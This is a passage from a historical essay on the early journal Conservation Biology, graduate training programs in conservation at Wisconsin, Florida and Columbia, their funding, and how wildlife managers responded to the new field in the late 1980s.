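| Genetics | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| Introduced species, disease, pollution, other work on communities and ecosystems | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
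| All | 30 | 34 | 37 | 101 |

The rule is crude because it excludes a few short notes that reported data and includes reviews and accounts of programs that a stricter reader would not call research. Titles can also mislead, and many articles fit more than one group. For example, a study of an endangered fish's genes counts here as genetics, and one on disease in ferrets counts as disease. Another person might sort a dozen or more articles differently, so small differences between the groups are not meaningful.

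Still, the articles reflect the founders' theoretical interests. Extinction, habitat and reserves make up the largest group, and together with genetics they account for 45 of the 101 articles. These were the subjects of the island theory and small-population genetics that Soulé and others had brought to the field.

The sharp drop in policy articles after 1987 is mostly the effect of one issue, October 1987. Six of its eight long articles were about development: projects in Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and elsewhere in tropical Asia, and the World Bank's policy on wild land. Without that issue, 1987 would have had five policy articles, the same number as each of the next two years.

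The growth in genetics and in work on particular species is harder to explain away. Together they rose from 8 of 30 articles in 1987 to 20 of 37 in 1989. The later articles included studies of the snail kite in Florida, fruit bats in the Mariana Islands and a beach mouse on the Gulf Coast. I can only guess why, but one likely reason is that a new journal has to begin with people its editor knows, who tend to write about large questions, and only later receives ordinary studies from strangers. Wildlife managers would also have found these subjects familiar, and researchers later tested whether the journal's papers differed from those in wildlife journals.

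Meine writes that botanists, ecosystem ecologists, marine biologists and agricultural scientists were underrepresented in the field's early years. The journal's articles mostly fit this description. Only about a dozen of the 101 articles were mainly about plants. Six were clearly about the sea, and four of those came from the special section of September 1989. Ecosystem ecologists evidently felt left out, since in October 1987 Charles Hall published a short piece called "Ecosystem ecologists are also conservation biologists." Agriculture was better represented than Meine's remark suggests, at least as a subject, with half a dozen articles on crops or livestock, including one on rare British pigs and one on rare British sheep.

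### An older rival and newer journals

When *Conservation Biology* was founded, biologists could already submit papers on rare species to an older journal, *Biological Conservation*. The clearest difference between the two is their ownership. According to the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Journal Partnership Structures*, the Society owns *Conservation Biology* and contracts a publisher for services, whereas *Biological Conservation* belongs to its publisher.

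Owning the journal let the Society print its bylaws and goals alongside the research and spend the earnings on other work. The two journals probably differed less in subject matter, since threatened species and nature reserves were obvious topics for both. The founders seem to have cared more about owning a journal than about creating a new kind of one.

The two journals are no longer quite rivals, as the Society now lists *Biological Conservation* as an affiliate, a category limited to for-profit journals that share the Society's values and can offer its members some benefits.

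Other journals followed. Meine lists *Ecological Applications* (1991), *Conservation Ecology* (1997) and *Frontiers in Ecology and the Environment* (2003), and notes that general journals such as *Science* and *Nature* also carried articles on conserving biodiversity. *Conservation Ecology*, since renamed *Ecology and Society*, was published online from the start. Its founders faced the same problem of judging work that crossed disciplines. *The Inaugural Issue of Conservation Ecology* describes the task as encouraging papers that are new and interdisciplinary and contain "grounded speculation," while getting rid of junk. The only method it offers is the wise judgment of editors and reviewers.

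The Society itself started two more journals, including *Conservation Letters*, launched in 2008 for short papers relevant to policy. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Science & Publications* calls it "our version of Ecology Letters," but Wiley owns it, and the Society's control is limited to choosing editors and guiding their work.

*Conservation Science and Practice*, which the Society does own, began in 2019 under Mark Schwartz. Carolina Murcia later succeeded him, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Announces New Editor-in-Chief for Conservation Science and Practice*. The new journal accepts case studies that use established methods and apply to only one species or place. Articles in *Conservation Biology* are now supposed to matter beyond the species, ecosystem and situation they describe. Some of the single-species studies from the late 1980s might not meet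 that standard. As *Conservation Biology* became more selective about general interest, the people who most needed to publish local results, many of them practitioners, had less reason to submit their work there. The 2019 journal partly solves this problem, but it puts the more practical papers in a less established publication.

### Standing, and doubts about what papers can do

By the early 2000s the journal described itself as the most influential and most frequently cited in its field. JSTOR's *Conservation Biology* repeats this description and quotes *Nature* calling the journal "required reading for ecologists throughout the world." This reads like publisher's copy and deserves some skepticism, but later figures support the general claim.

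The usual measure of a journal's influence is its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations in one year to articles from the two years before. The journal's was 4.8 in 2016 and 6.3 in 2022, when it ranked 3rd of 64 journals on biodiversity conservation and 15th of 169 in ecology. Another measure, based on its most cited papers over five years, put it sixth in its field. Half of the citations it received in 2021 were to work about 13 years old or older, which the impact factor doesn't count. The Society's *Conservation Letters* had a higher impact factor, 7.1, when *Conservation Biology*'s was 4.8, so *Conservation Biology* is a leading conservation journal but no longer clearly the leading one.

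Citations show that researchers use each other's papers, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone saved a species, and some of the people closest to the journal worried about this. Ehrenfeld's 2000 essay took its title from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which Field Marshal Kutuzov understands that no commander can really control a great battle. Traill (2010), in *Wilson Lab Journal Club*, summarizes Ehrenfeld's argument that scientists are wrong to assume more knowledge by itself will stop or even slow extinctions, because the forces behind them are too large and complex for science and reason to manage. Ehrenfeld preferred simple, local efforts that let people see whether they were working. His doubts about the value of more knowledge were quite an admission from someone who had spent years editing a journal meant to add to it, though he had already expressed similar doubts in *The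 Arrogance of Humanism*.

Berger, whose rhino research Brussard had defended, made a more concrete complaint in the Society's newsletter in 2009. In the 1990s, he was at a remote site in Namibia for meetings about how large rhino populations would need to be in the distant future. Poachers attacked during a meeting, and the rangers and local biologists left with armed guards. He wrote that Americans could think about rhinos 50 generations ahead, but Africans had lost more than 95 percent of their black rhinos in three generations. He did not think genetics was a waste of time, but he asked how many more studies of a known threat, particularly climate change, the field needed before it used its findings.

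This is a fair criticism of a field that measures success by papers published, but a journal can only partly address it. An editor can ask for research that bears on decisions but has no power to hire rangers. If the field's members stopped publishing, they would also soon lose the university posts that pay for much of its research.

### Editors and publishing model

Noss succeeded Ehrenfeld as editor in 1993 and served until 1997. Gary Meffe then edited the journal for 12 years, and Erica Fleishman took over on January 1, 2010. The Society was by then choosing editors who had already contributed to its publications. Noss and Meffe had both written for the journal in its first two years, and Fleishman had edited the Society's newsletter since 1994. Fleishman called starting the newsletter primarily a business decision, because moving the Society's news out of the journal saved pages for peer-reviewed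 articles.

Mark Burgman of the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa is the editor-in-chief in 2026, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *Society Staff*. He has worked on models for fisheries, forestry, mining and national park planning. Frith Jarrad, who works from Melbourne, has been managing editor since 2013. Austin Kane joined as senior editor in April 2026.

Wiley now publishes the journal six times a year. It has been online only since January 2021, although readers can still order printed copies. The *Conservation Biology* record from UNAM, Mexico's national university, lists it as a hybrid journal, meaning some articles are free to read and others require a subscription. *Conservation Letters* is fully open access.

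A hybrid journal can exclude both readers without a subscription and authors who cannot pay to make an article free to read, which is awkward for a global society. Members in developing countries get the online journal free, and the Society cites fee waivers and lower barriers as a reason for owning journals outright. It also pairs experienced scientists with authors who want help before publication, mainly those from developing and non-English-speaking countries.

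## Graduate programs in conservation biology

Most people who wrote for *Conservation Biology* in its first years had trained in other subjects, but within about a decade universities were offering degrees in conservation biology. Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, wrote that the field was for the first time "formally educating a new generation of students as conservation biologists." Meffe, who became the journal's editor that year, welcomed the new courses and degrees but complained in the same paper that American universities had "high disciplinary walls" and rewarded conformity.

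A few enthusiasts can start a society or a journal in their spare time. A graduate program is harder to start because it needs professors to teach and supervise, money to support students, and the right to award a degree. University departments controlled most of these.

### The 1990 survey

*Graduate Education in Conservation Biology*, a 1990 survey by Susan Jacobson in the Society's journal, described 16 graduate programs. Some belonged to resource management departments and others to biology departments, so the new field was developing within older ones while conservation biologists set up their own society. Jacobson was herself assistant director of a program at the University of Florida.

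Jacobson named four obstacles: how universities divide into departments, how they reward their staff, a shortage of money, and a lack of model curricula.

A department hires professors and recommends them for tenure mostly for research in its own subject, so a zoologist who teaches a course with an anthropologist takes on extra work that may earn little credit from other zoologists. In 2006, *A Graduate Education Framework for Tropical Conservation and Development*, by Kainer, Schmink and colleagues, still listed inflexible administration and heavier service duties for faculty among the difficulties of running an interdisciplinary program. Students feared that time spent on practical problems might not count in an academic career, and that explaining why their research mattered to society could look like advocacy.

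The lack of a model curriculum made the other problems worse. A new chemistry department can largely copy an old one, but the founders of a conservation program had to decide for themselves how much genetics, economics and anthropology a student needed. Each added subject took time from another. Kainer and colleagues noted that few academics or employers would give up depth in one discipline for breadth across several, and that a national committee had warned reformers in 1995 not to make degrees much longer.

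Kainer and colleagues cite Jacobson's survey and two later ones as evidence that, besides scientific training, conservation employers looked for skills in languages, communication, leadership, negotiation and policy analysis. A student could easily finish a doctorate in zoology without studying any of these skills.

### Wisconsin: a master's degree outside the departments

The University of Wisconsin–Madison established its graduate program in Conservation Biology and Sustainable Development in 1990. Stanley Temple, a professor of wildlife ecology and later president of the Society, helped create the program and designed and taught its central course. These details come from *Conservator Of Biological Diversity*, a 1997 profile from the university's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences. The profile also calls the program one of the best of its kind, but this is weak evidence because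 the profile was written to mark an award to Temple.

Some wildlife departments objected to the new field, but Temple, one of its main builders, was a professor at Wisconsin in a department that trained wildlife managers.

The program belonged to the Institute for Environmental Studies rather than to Temple's department. The university had reorganized the institute as an independent academic unit in 1970, and renamed it the Nelson Institute in 2002. By 1990 the institute ran graduate programs in land resources and environmental monitoring, so it knew how to manage a degree that drew on several departments. The program offered a master of science. Doctoral students elsewhere in the university could take it as a minor, according to AASHE's *MS in Conservation Biology & Sustainable Development* (2016), an entry in a directory of sustainability programs. The College of Letters and Science and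 the agricultural college helped run the program.

The Nelson Institute told applicants to the program with strictly biological interests that botany, wildlife ecology or zoology might suit them better. This was probably sensible, because it kept the institute from competing with those departments for the same students and let it concentrate on the economic and social questions they were less likely to teach.

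Outside money came later, when the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation awarded Wisconsin $245,000 to support students planning careers in conservation, to be spent over four years (Sinclair 2000, *Environmental institute awarded $245,000 for fellowships*). Each fellow could get up to $32,000 toward tuition, an internship at a nonprofit conservation organization and loan repayment, so the grant would cover seven or eight full awards. Wisconsin shared $2.61 million with Cornell, Duke, Michigan, Montana and Yale. According to the Doris Duke Foundation's *Promoting Conservation Leadership*, the six grants ranged from $245,000 to $625,000, so Wisconsin's was at the bottom of the range.

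By 2011 the program had only a few students. In the Nelson Institute's *EnviroPros@10*, Nathan Schulfer, who was one of them and now directs the institute's professional programs, recalled the decline. As enrollment fell, the program committee began to consider training only professionals and leaving research to another of the institute's degrees. Enrollment may have fallen partly because students had many more programs to choose from by then than in 1990.

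The university helped settle the question by offering start-up funds for programs that would keep their own tuition revenue. The institute also had a new dean, Paul Robbins, who wanted to train "a new kind of conservation practitioner." A professional master's in environmental conservation replaced the old program and took its first applications in the fall of 2013. The last student in the old program graduated in 2014.

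The new degree dropped the research thesis. Students instead spend at least eight weeks working for a host organization, produce a substantial report or something else the organization can use, and present the work in a seminar, according to UW–Madison's *Environmental Conservation, MS*. In its first ten years, the degree and a smaller companion program in environmental monitoring together produced more than 230 graduates. About 49 came from the companion program, leaving roughly 180 from the conservation degree. Measured by graduates, the change was a success, though the degree no longer has "conservation biology" in its name.

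### Florida: a certificate and an endowment

The University of Florida took a different approach, and its best-known program began in anthropology. Charles Wagley, an anthropologist of Brazil, moved to Florida from Columbia University in the early 1970s and started a Tropical South America Program. Marianne Schmink, who worked closely with Wagley and helped found the programs that followed, gives a first-hand account in *Charles Wagley's legacy of Interdisciplinary Graduate Research and Training Programs* (2014).

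Wagley's program spent only about $75,000 from 1972 to 1980, and supported more than 45 students and faculty members. Much of the money went to students early in their studies, so that they could visit the place where they hoped to do research before writing a full proposal. Fifteen students received summer grants averaging $1,800 between 1974 and 1977, and eleven of them went on to win larger grants from outside the university. Schmink presents this as an immediate return on the investment, but Wagley presumably chose promising students, and some would have won the larger grants anyway.

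After the money ran out, the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation provided five years of funding in 1980 for a successor, the Amazon Research and Training Program. The program's first annual budget was $36,300. It added a seminar open to biologists and social scientists, in which students had to develop research projects they could submit for funding. It also brought in visiting scholars and mailed a newsletter to researchers on the Amazon, many of whom worked in isolation. By 1989, the mailing list had more than 700 names.

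The program mainly studied the development of the Amazon until the late 1980s. Then, according to the University of Florida TCD Program's *Program History*, large new grants paid for Latin American and Caribbean students in the social and biological sciences, and the program became the Tropical Conservation and Development (TCD) program. One donor was the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, whose *University of Florida, Tropical Conservation and Development Program* page lists a 1990 award of $1.2 million over three years. That is $400,000 a year, about eleven times what the Amazon program had started with, unadjusted for inflation.

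The program is part of the Center for Latin American Studies and does not grant degrees. Students enroll in a department such as anthropology or zoology, do their thesis there, and also earn an interdisciplinary certificate, which works much like a minor. By 2005 students came from 20 academic units, and about half were from Latin America and other tropical regions. Between 1988 and 2005 the program awarded 248 year-long fellowships to 145 students from 27 countries.

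A certificate avoids much of the trouble with departments. A zoology department keeps its student, its professor and its degree, so it has little reason to object. The certificate also partly protects students, because they can still apply for jobs as zoologists. But the program depends on people whose main obligations are elsewhere. Florida addressed this by creating a small core faculty, which had six members in the mid-2000s. Three held joint, tenure-track appointments in the program and a department, and two others were outside the usual professorial track, which gave them more time to work with students and run the program.

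Kainer and colleagues, several of whom taught in the program, reported that biologists often saw it as a social science program, while social scientists thought it emphasized conservation more than development. That could mean the program balanced the disciplines fairly, or that neither group quite regarded it as its own.

In 2000 the program obtained a $4 million endowment from the Ford Foundation and the state of Florida. At the 4 or 5 percent payout common for universities, this would bring in $160,000 to $200,000 a year. That is much less than the MacArthur grant provided each year, but the income does not stop after three years. The endowment also helped attract other money, and from 2000 to 2010 the program was a partner in a National Science Foundation training grant on tropical forests.

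The University of Florida TCD Program is still running and was advertising for a new director in October 2026. By its own count, it has trained more than 500 graduate students since 1980, including those in the Amazon program, and has about 80 now. Wisconsin's original degree lasted 24 years, and its institute mentions no endowment of this kind. Two programs are too few to prove anything about funding, but a program can survive a few years of low enrollment more easily if part of its income does not depend on students.

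Florida also had a separate program in its wildlife department. John Robinson, a zoologist, joined the university in 1980 and set up the Program for Studies in Tropical Conservation to train graduate students from tropical countries, according to William & Mary's *John Robinson*. Jacobson was the program's assistant director. She and Robinson argued for cross-disciplinary education in *Training the New Conservationist*, which listed an address in the Department of Wildlife and Range Sciences. By the time it came out in 1990, Robinson had left for the New York Zoological Society, whose conservation work he went on to direct for many years. He later became president of the Society for Conservation Biology.

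### Paying universities to cooperate

A larger experiment, a $2 million initiative called Integrated Approaches to Training in Conservation and Sustainable Development, began in 1988. It brought in 36 academic institutions and gave grants to 11 of them. If all the money had gone to those 11, each would have received an average of about $180,000 over five years, enough to support a few students but not to hire a professor permanently.

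*Evaluating impacts on graduate education*, an assessment from the University of Florida, reports that the participating institutions created 475 new courses, seminars, internships and research projects between 1988 and 1993, and that more than 460 faculty members took an active part. The number of graduate students in the programs quadrupled to 683, and the number involved more loosely more than doubled to 988.

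Universities with grants did better than those without on several measures, including outside funding and links between disciplines. They brought in more social scientists and humanities scholars, although natural scientists still made up 60 percent of the faculty across the initiative. Student numbers also grew more at the universities with grants.

It is harder to tell how much of this the grants caused. Foundations tend to give money to programs that already look strong, and interest in the subject was growing everywhere. The most useful measure is whether universities made the new curriculum a formal, permanent part of their teaching, because that should outlast a grant. Sixty percent of those with grants did so, compared with 47 percent of those without. With only 11 grant holders, that gap amounts to one or two universities. Those without grants may have made the change because joining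 the initiative gave sympathetic professors an argument to use with their deans.

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation, also funded individuals, though most were well past graduate school. Pew made conservation and the environment a formal program area in 1984, and its early priorities included forests and wilderness on public land, planning and public education, according to SNAC's *The Pew Charitable Trusts. Conservation and the Environment Program*. It later started the Pew Scholars Program, which gave 50 conservationists $150,000 each in about five years, according to High Country News' *How to nominate an environmental innovator*. The recipients included ecologists, economists, philosophers and lawyers. One was Reed Noss, who edited *Conservation Biology* in the mid-1990s.

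The grants to Pew scholars come to $7.5 million, almost four times the budget of the initiative for 36 institutions. One Pew scholar got nearly as much as a university with a training grant could expect on average. A grant to an individual is simpler to arrange because the recipient does not have to persuade a faculty committee, but it does not create a course for later students.

### Textbooks and the number of programs

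Textbooks gradually made up for the lack of model curricula. Richard Primack's *Essentials of Conservation Biology* came out in 1993, *Principles of Conservation Biology* by Meffe and C. Ronald Carroll in 1994, and Malcolm Hunter's *Fundamentals of Conservation Biology* in 1996. Professors who had never taught the subject could now follow a textbook, and students at different universities would learn roughly the same things.

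In their textbook, Meffe and Carroll defined conservation biology as an integrative approach that draws on basic biology, resource management fields such as fisheries and wildlife, and social sciences, including philosophy and economics. This definition was generous to wildlife managers because it counted their experience as a source of the field's principles. Meffe then edited the journal for 12 years, so he had considerable influence over both what students read and what researchers published.

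Courses in conservation biology were multiplying. In 1995 the journal *Conservation Biology* published a directory of graduate programs by Jacobson and colleagues. They had asked for descriptions from universities that were represented at the Society's 1993 meeting, listed in a national directory of conservation organizations, or part of the training initiative. The Society later put the directory online, where it grew to more than 60 programs and more than 500 professors, according to the Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

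The directory listed almost four times as many programs as the 16 in Jacobson's survey, but the two counts are not really comparable. Programs wrote their own descriptions for the directory, and any department chair or professor could ask to join. Some were probably new degrees, and others were older ecology or wildlife programs that had started to describe themselves differently. Even so, a department would not bother to relabel a program unless it thought the name would attract students.

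Programs that gave policy and biology comparable weight seem to have been much less common than programs with "conservation" in the description. In 1996 New York State approved a master's degree in biodiversity, conservation and policy at Albany, which the biology department would run with the university's public policy program. Students would study ecology and conservation biology alongside economic theory and policymaking. According to the University at Albany's *Master Of Science Program In Biodiversity, Conservation And Policy Given Final Approval*, it would be only the fourth program of its kind in the country, though the university had an obvious interest in making its degree sound rare.

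### Were the graduates any use?

In 1997 Noss, the journal's outgoing editor, published an attack on universities' record in training conservation biologists. According to the summary by Melnick and Pearl (1997) in *Center for Environmental Research and Conservation (CERC)*, Noss argued that professors and students were so narrow in outlook that universities failed to produce graduates who could get jobs in government agencies or private conservation organizations, or who would contribute much to conservation if hired.

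The claim about jobs may have been too sweeping. According to the 1997 profile, Temple's 46 graduate students had gone on to careers in conservation, although a supervisor with good contacts and a strong reputation is not typical. The complaint about narrowness is more convincing, partly because so many people inside universities shared it. Meffe thought the field was still "too academic" and that much of its activity took place in agencies, advocacy groups and even the industries that extract natural resources.

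Don Melnick and Mary Pearl described a center that Columbia University had formed with New York's natural history museum, its botanical garden and two conservation organizations, one of which ran the Bronx Zoo. Staff from all five institutions could teach and supervise students, so a student interested in field conservation might learn from someone who worked in it. Joint committees helped run the programs and gave each partner some say in them.

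The center's two-year master's degree in conservation biology had a professional track and an academic track for students planning to pursue a doctorate. All students had to take core courses in natural science and environmental policy and complete an internship and a thesis. Professional students could intern at a conservation organization or government agency and turn that work into a report or policy proposal that served as the thesis. Wisconsin adopted a similar arrangement for its whole program about fifteen years later.

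Columbia's doctorate, in ecology and evolutionary biology, was more conventional. Students did original research, but they also had to earn a certificate in environmental policy, which required six courses, an internship, a problem-solving workshop and an interdisciplinary paper. Social science students could take a parallel certificate in conservation biology.

Wisconsin, Florida and Columbia did not offer a separate doctorate in conservation biology. Wisconsin offered the subject as a master's degree or a doctoral minor, Florida offered a certificate to students in other departments, and Columbia's doctorate kept an older name. Other universities may have offered a separate doctorate. The pattern makes sense because a doctorate mainly qualifies people for academic jobs, and most of those jobs were still in biology and similar departments. An unfamiliar doctorate would therefore have been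 riskier for a student than an unfamiliar certificate.

Later researchers tried to find out what graduates needed. In 2009 Matthew Muir and Mark Schwartz published *Academic Research Training for a Nonacademic Workplace*, a case study of the mismatch between graduate training and the jobs of alumni who worked in conservation. Schwartz, who later became the first editor of the Society's journal for practical studies, also worked with Blickley, Deiner, Garbach and others on a 2013 study of the skills that employers outside universities wanted.

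Blickley and colleagues distinguished a skill, meaning competence in a subject or task, from a signal, meaning something in a résumé or interview that shows an employer the applicant has the skill. Graduates can learn some skills on the job, but they are more likely to be hired if they can already show that they have the essential ones. A thesis is a good signal that someone can do research, but an employer can't infer much from it about whether the same person can run a meeting of angry ranchers or manage a budget. On this view, an internship or a policy certificate is valuable partly for what students learn and partly as evidence they can show employers.

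The complaints continued. In *A view of the global conservation job market*, Lucas (2017) argued that the need for well-trained conservation scientists and managers had never been greater, but that training had lagged behind and students had little information on how to get it. Lucas cited Jacobson's survey, then 27 years old, among the earlier work on the problem. Some complaints may be unavoidable, because conservation employers range from village projects to federal agencies and zoos, and a two-year degree that prepared students equally well for all of them would probably be rather shallow.

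### Fellowships after the doctorate

The Smith fellowships, which the Society for Conservation Biology took over in 2005, brought biologists into applied research after they had finished a doctorate. Fellows could first earn a recognized qualification in the ordinary way, so nobody had to redesign a degree or persuade a department. When the Nature Conservancy ran the program, the practitioners who mentored fellows came from its own staff. The 2006 class was the first under the Society, and Michael Dombeck served as the program's executive director.

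The fellowships began in 1998, a decade after the training initiative and eight years after Wisconsin's degree, so they had no part in creating the first graduate programs. They supported only five or six fellows a year under the Conservancy, while the training initiative had 683 graduate students enrolled by its end. Such a fellowship can better prepare a few promising scientists, but universities have to train them first. AI safety has relied on fellowships much earlier in its development, often for people who have not finished a doctorate.

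Universities struggled to pay for that earlier stage. *A Deficit of Conservation Experts*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy asking donors to help, argued that funding for graduate training in environmental biology had lagged while costs rose sharply. It warned of a shortage of experts as the baby-boom generation retired. Many of those who founded the field and taught its first students belonged to that generation or the one before it.

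## How wildlife managers responded

Some of the new graduate programs were in or next to wildlife departments, so wildlife managers saw conservation biology closely. They had some reason to find it irritating, because their own society and journal were fifty years old, and now a group of mostly university ecologists and geneticists had founded another society and journal to do what sounded like much the same work.

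Wildlife managers argued, roughly, that they had been trying to keep species alive since Aldo Leopold's day. They had decades of field data and worked in the agencies that managed the land, and they feared that people trained in theory would ignore both the data and the agencies. Not every wildlife manager agreed, and by 1990 some were arguing in print that their profession had left a gap for someone else to fill.

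### Leopold and the harriers

Gawlik, who worked in a wildlife department at Texas A&M University, argued that most of the features Soulé had said set conservation biology apart were already in Leopold's work. Soulé's list included concern for all species, a long time scale and the use of several disciplines. In *Game Management* (1933), Leopold wrote that managers should let people see and enjoy all kinds of wildlife, not only the animals they hunt. He also wanted ecologists to study economics, history, geography, botany and agronomy, which is close to what the founders of interdisciplinary degrees asked for forty years later.

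One of Gawlik's main examples was Frances Hamerstrom's study of northern harriers, hawks that hunt over marshes and grassland. In 1957 Hamerstrom wanted to know whether harriers mate for life, so she had to mark the birds with colors and work out how to tell their ages and sexes. She found that they don't mate for life, so she asked what did determine their pairings. Over the following years she recorded the birds' nests, young, food and migration, as well as local farming practices and prey numbers.

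This detail proved useful when DDT came into use in the area. Harriers and voles both stayed fairly numerous, so a simple count would not have revealed a problem. But the harriers were behaving oddly and raising few young, and Hamerstrom and her colleagues traced the trouble to the insecticide. She also drew on theory. In 1985 she and two coauthors reported that the supply of voles determined how many harriers bred and how they paired, and that their data fitted an existing model of when several females will share one male.

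This is good evidence that wildlife researchers did more than count ducks. It is weaker as a defense of the whole profession, because Frances and Frederick Hamerstrom were Leopold's own students and hardly typical. Soulé had anticipated the argument in 1985. He granted that individual wildlife biologists honored Leopold's ethic, but pointed out that most management money had to go to commercial and recreational uses. Spending figures from the 1970s support him, though Gawlik could still be right about where the ideas came from.

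### The Louisville paper of 1988

Wildlife managers met in Louisville, Kentucky, in March 1988 for the North American Wildlife and Natural Resources Conference, where Stanley Temple chaired a session called "Conservation Biology: An Introduction." Temple was unusually well placed to mediate between the managers and the conservation biologists. He helped build the new field and held the University of Wisconsin professorship that Leopold had held first, according to the Aldo Leopold Foundation's *Stanley Temple*.

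Temple and five others wrote "What's So New About Conservation Biology?" for the Wildlife Management Institute's *Transactions of the Fifty-third North American Wildlife and Natural Resources Conference* (1988). Two of the five, Soulé and Peter Brussard, had helped found the new society. Hal Salwasser worked for the U.S. Forest Service and had already published on how large a population must be to survive. Eric Bolen was at Texas Tech University, and James Teer was at the Welder Wildlife Foundation in Texas. In the week of the conference, Teer also became president of The Wildlife Society, according to its newsletter, *The Wildlifer* (1988).

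All six signed the whole text, so it reads as a negotiated statement, and their individual opinions are hard to make out. They described conservation biology as the newest branch of applied ecology, alongside forestry, fisheries and wildlife management. They wrote that members of both fields mostly thought of themselves as naturalists and worried about the same damage. They then listed the differences.

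| | Wildlife management | Conservation biology |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Adjusting the size of animal populations | Maintaining biological diversity |
| Source of its ideas | Mostly field evidence | Mostly theory |
| Species covered | Birds, mammals and other higher vertebrates, with some favored | All, on equal terms |
| Members' education | Fairly uniform | More varied |
| Main employers | Government agencies | Universities |

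The contrast is a little too simple. The paper also says that conservation biologists drew on both theory and field evidence, and that they treated all species equally "at least in principle." That qualification was necessary because the new journal gave plants little space in its early issues.

The row on employers may matter most. The authors noted that this difference set managers against researchers, who had never got on especially well. A manager has to set this year's deer hunting limit and answers to an agency and the public, while a professor can spend three years on a model and answers to referees. Some of the friction between wildlife management and conservation biology was probably this older friction between managers and researchers.

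The authors also reviewed the 889 papers that *The Journal of Wildlife Management* published from 1982 to 1987 and judged that only 75, or 8 percent, were on topics suitable for *Conservation Biology*. They took this as a sign that the two fields overlapped very little.

The 8 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors gave no criteria for what counted as suitable, and *Conservation Biology* had published only a handful of issues they could compare the papers with. More importantly, 8 percent of a large journal is still a fair number of papers. The authors counted 75 in six years, or about twelve a year, while *Conservation Biology* published about 34 research articles a year from 1987 to 1989. By that count, the wildlife journal was already publishing more than a third as much conservation biology as the new journal would.

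They also did not count the papers in *Conservation Biology* that could have appeared in a wildlife journal. *Conservation Biology* printed many studies of particular species, and a wildlife journal might well have taken the ones on birds and mammals. Wildlife researchers studied genetics too. In 1989 The Wildlife Society gave its award for an article to a paper on the genetic purity of Columbian white-tailed deer, which Thomas Gavin and Bernie May had published in *The Journal of Wildlife Management*.

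The Louisville authors credited conservation biologists with drawing attention to biological diversity, developing new methods for managing small populations, and bringing a fresh outlook. They conceded that Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act and the National Forest Management Act before the field existed, but thought the current level of interest in diversity "probably would not have come from traditional wildlife managers." Teer co-wrote this in the week he became the wildlife managers' president.

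The paper also gave conservation biologists fairly pointed instructions. The six told them to learn the wildlife literature, make sure their work was of some use in the real world, and test their theories against the data that wildlife managers had already collected, which "cannot and should not be ignored." They wanted wildlife managers to read about conservation biology and attend training in population viability analysis, a method for estimating how likely a population is to survive. They also wanted wildlife degrees to include coursework on the subject. They urged both groups to publish in each other's journals, hold joint meetings and stop dwelling on who owned what territory.

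Some wildlife researchers were already following this advice. At the same conference, Larry Harris of the University of Florida presented a film about connecting public lands in the Southeast with strips of habitat. One example was the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of southern pine forests. Conecuh National Forest alone could support only 125 colonies. Harris calculated that a strip five miles long and two and a half miles wide would connect Conecuh and a neighboring state forest to Eglin Air Force Base, creating a single tract of 817,000 acres, large enough for a lasting population. The strip would add only about 1 percent to the land already publicly owned.

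Harris thought developers would soon close the remaining routes, so agencies had to buy the connecting land quickly or give up on the larger mammals. Simberloff and Cox had been more cautious about corridors in the new journal's first issue. Harris made his argument at a wildlife conference, but it was clearly conservation biology, and a very good example of what Soulé meant by a crisis discipline.

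### Teer as president

Teer had already joined the argument in 1988, when *The Journal of Wildlife Management* published his review of the book that came out of the Ann Arbor conference. Gawlik lists the review among the works that debated whether a new professional group was needed. As president, however, Teer seems to have had other worries. He did not mention conservation biology in his September 1988 and July 1989 columns or in his 1989 presidential address.

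Teer's main concern in the address was political influence. Writing in The Wildlife Society's *The Wildlifer* (1989), he called hiring a director of conservation affairs the organization's highest priority. Members had endorsed the idea in every survey, but he lacked the money because foundations and corporations had turned him down. He calculated that raising dues by $5 for 8,500 members would bring in $42,500, about enough for a salary, but the governing council expected the post and its programs to cost $80,000 a year.

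Two senior staff members were already sending Congress and the agencies comments on wetlands, farm policy, Alaskan oil and federal budgets, even though the organization had no director. The Society for Conservation Biology would not open a policy office for many years, so in the late 1980s the older organization did more of the day-to-day work on legislation.

Close ties to government also seem to have made it harder for wildlife managers to criticize public agencies. Around this time The Wildlife Society appealed against a decision by one of the large public land agencies, for the first time in its history, and the agency rejected the appeal. Some of the agency's staff were members of the society. Teer told readers that they need not be "charitable or timid even with our own kin" when they saw a decision they could improve. The fact that he had to say this half a century after the society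 began suggests that members had usually been reluctant to criticize their colleagues and employers. This was less of a problem for university scientists, if it was one at all.

The council faced a hard case in the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest that timber companies wanted to cut. Members in the Northwest Section and the Oregon and Washington chapters recommended listing the bird as endangered in part of its range and threatened in the rest. According to The Wildlife Society's *The Wildlifer* (1989), the council declined to recommend endangered status but agreed to write a strong statement of concern. By the spring of 1989, the council was telling the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service that the owl had too little protection on federal land. *The Wildlifer* (1989) also reported that the service announced in April that it intended to list the owl as threatened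 throughout its range.

The council was slower than its local members wanted, but its position was close to the government's. It was also dealing with how much habitat a declining species needs, a question that conservation biologists regarded as theirs.

Teer disagreed with some conservationists, though not clearly with conservation biologists, about whether to leave nature alone. In The Wildlife Society's *The Wildlifer* (1988), he complained that the National Park Service had drifted into a policy of "no management." About 19,000 elk and more than 3,000 bison were living on the northern range around Yellowstone. Aspen and willow were declining there, beaver had disappeared, and most biologists agreed that biological diversity had fallen, though they disagreed about the cause. Teer used biological diversity, conservation biology's favorite concept, to argue for active management, the traditional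 remedy of wildlife managers.

Soulé would probably have accepted the general point. In his 1985 article he called a passive role for managers unrealistic and wrote that nature reserves would need to cull animals, remove introduced species, and move animals artificially. The two professions could have arrived at the same number of elk for Yellowstone, but for different reasons. A manager might cut a herd to keep it healthy for hunters or to protect its food supply, while a conservation biologist might do it for the sake of other species.

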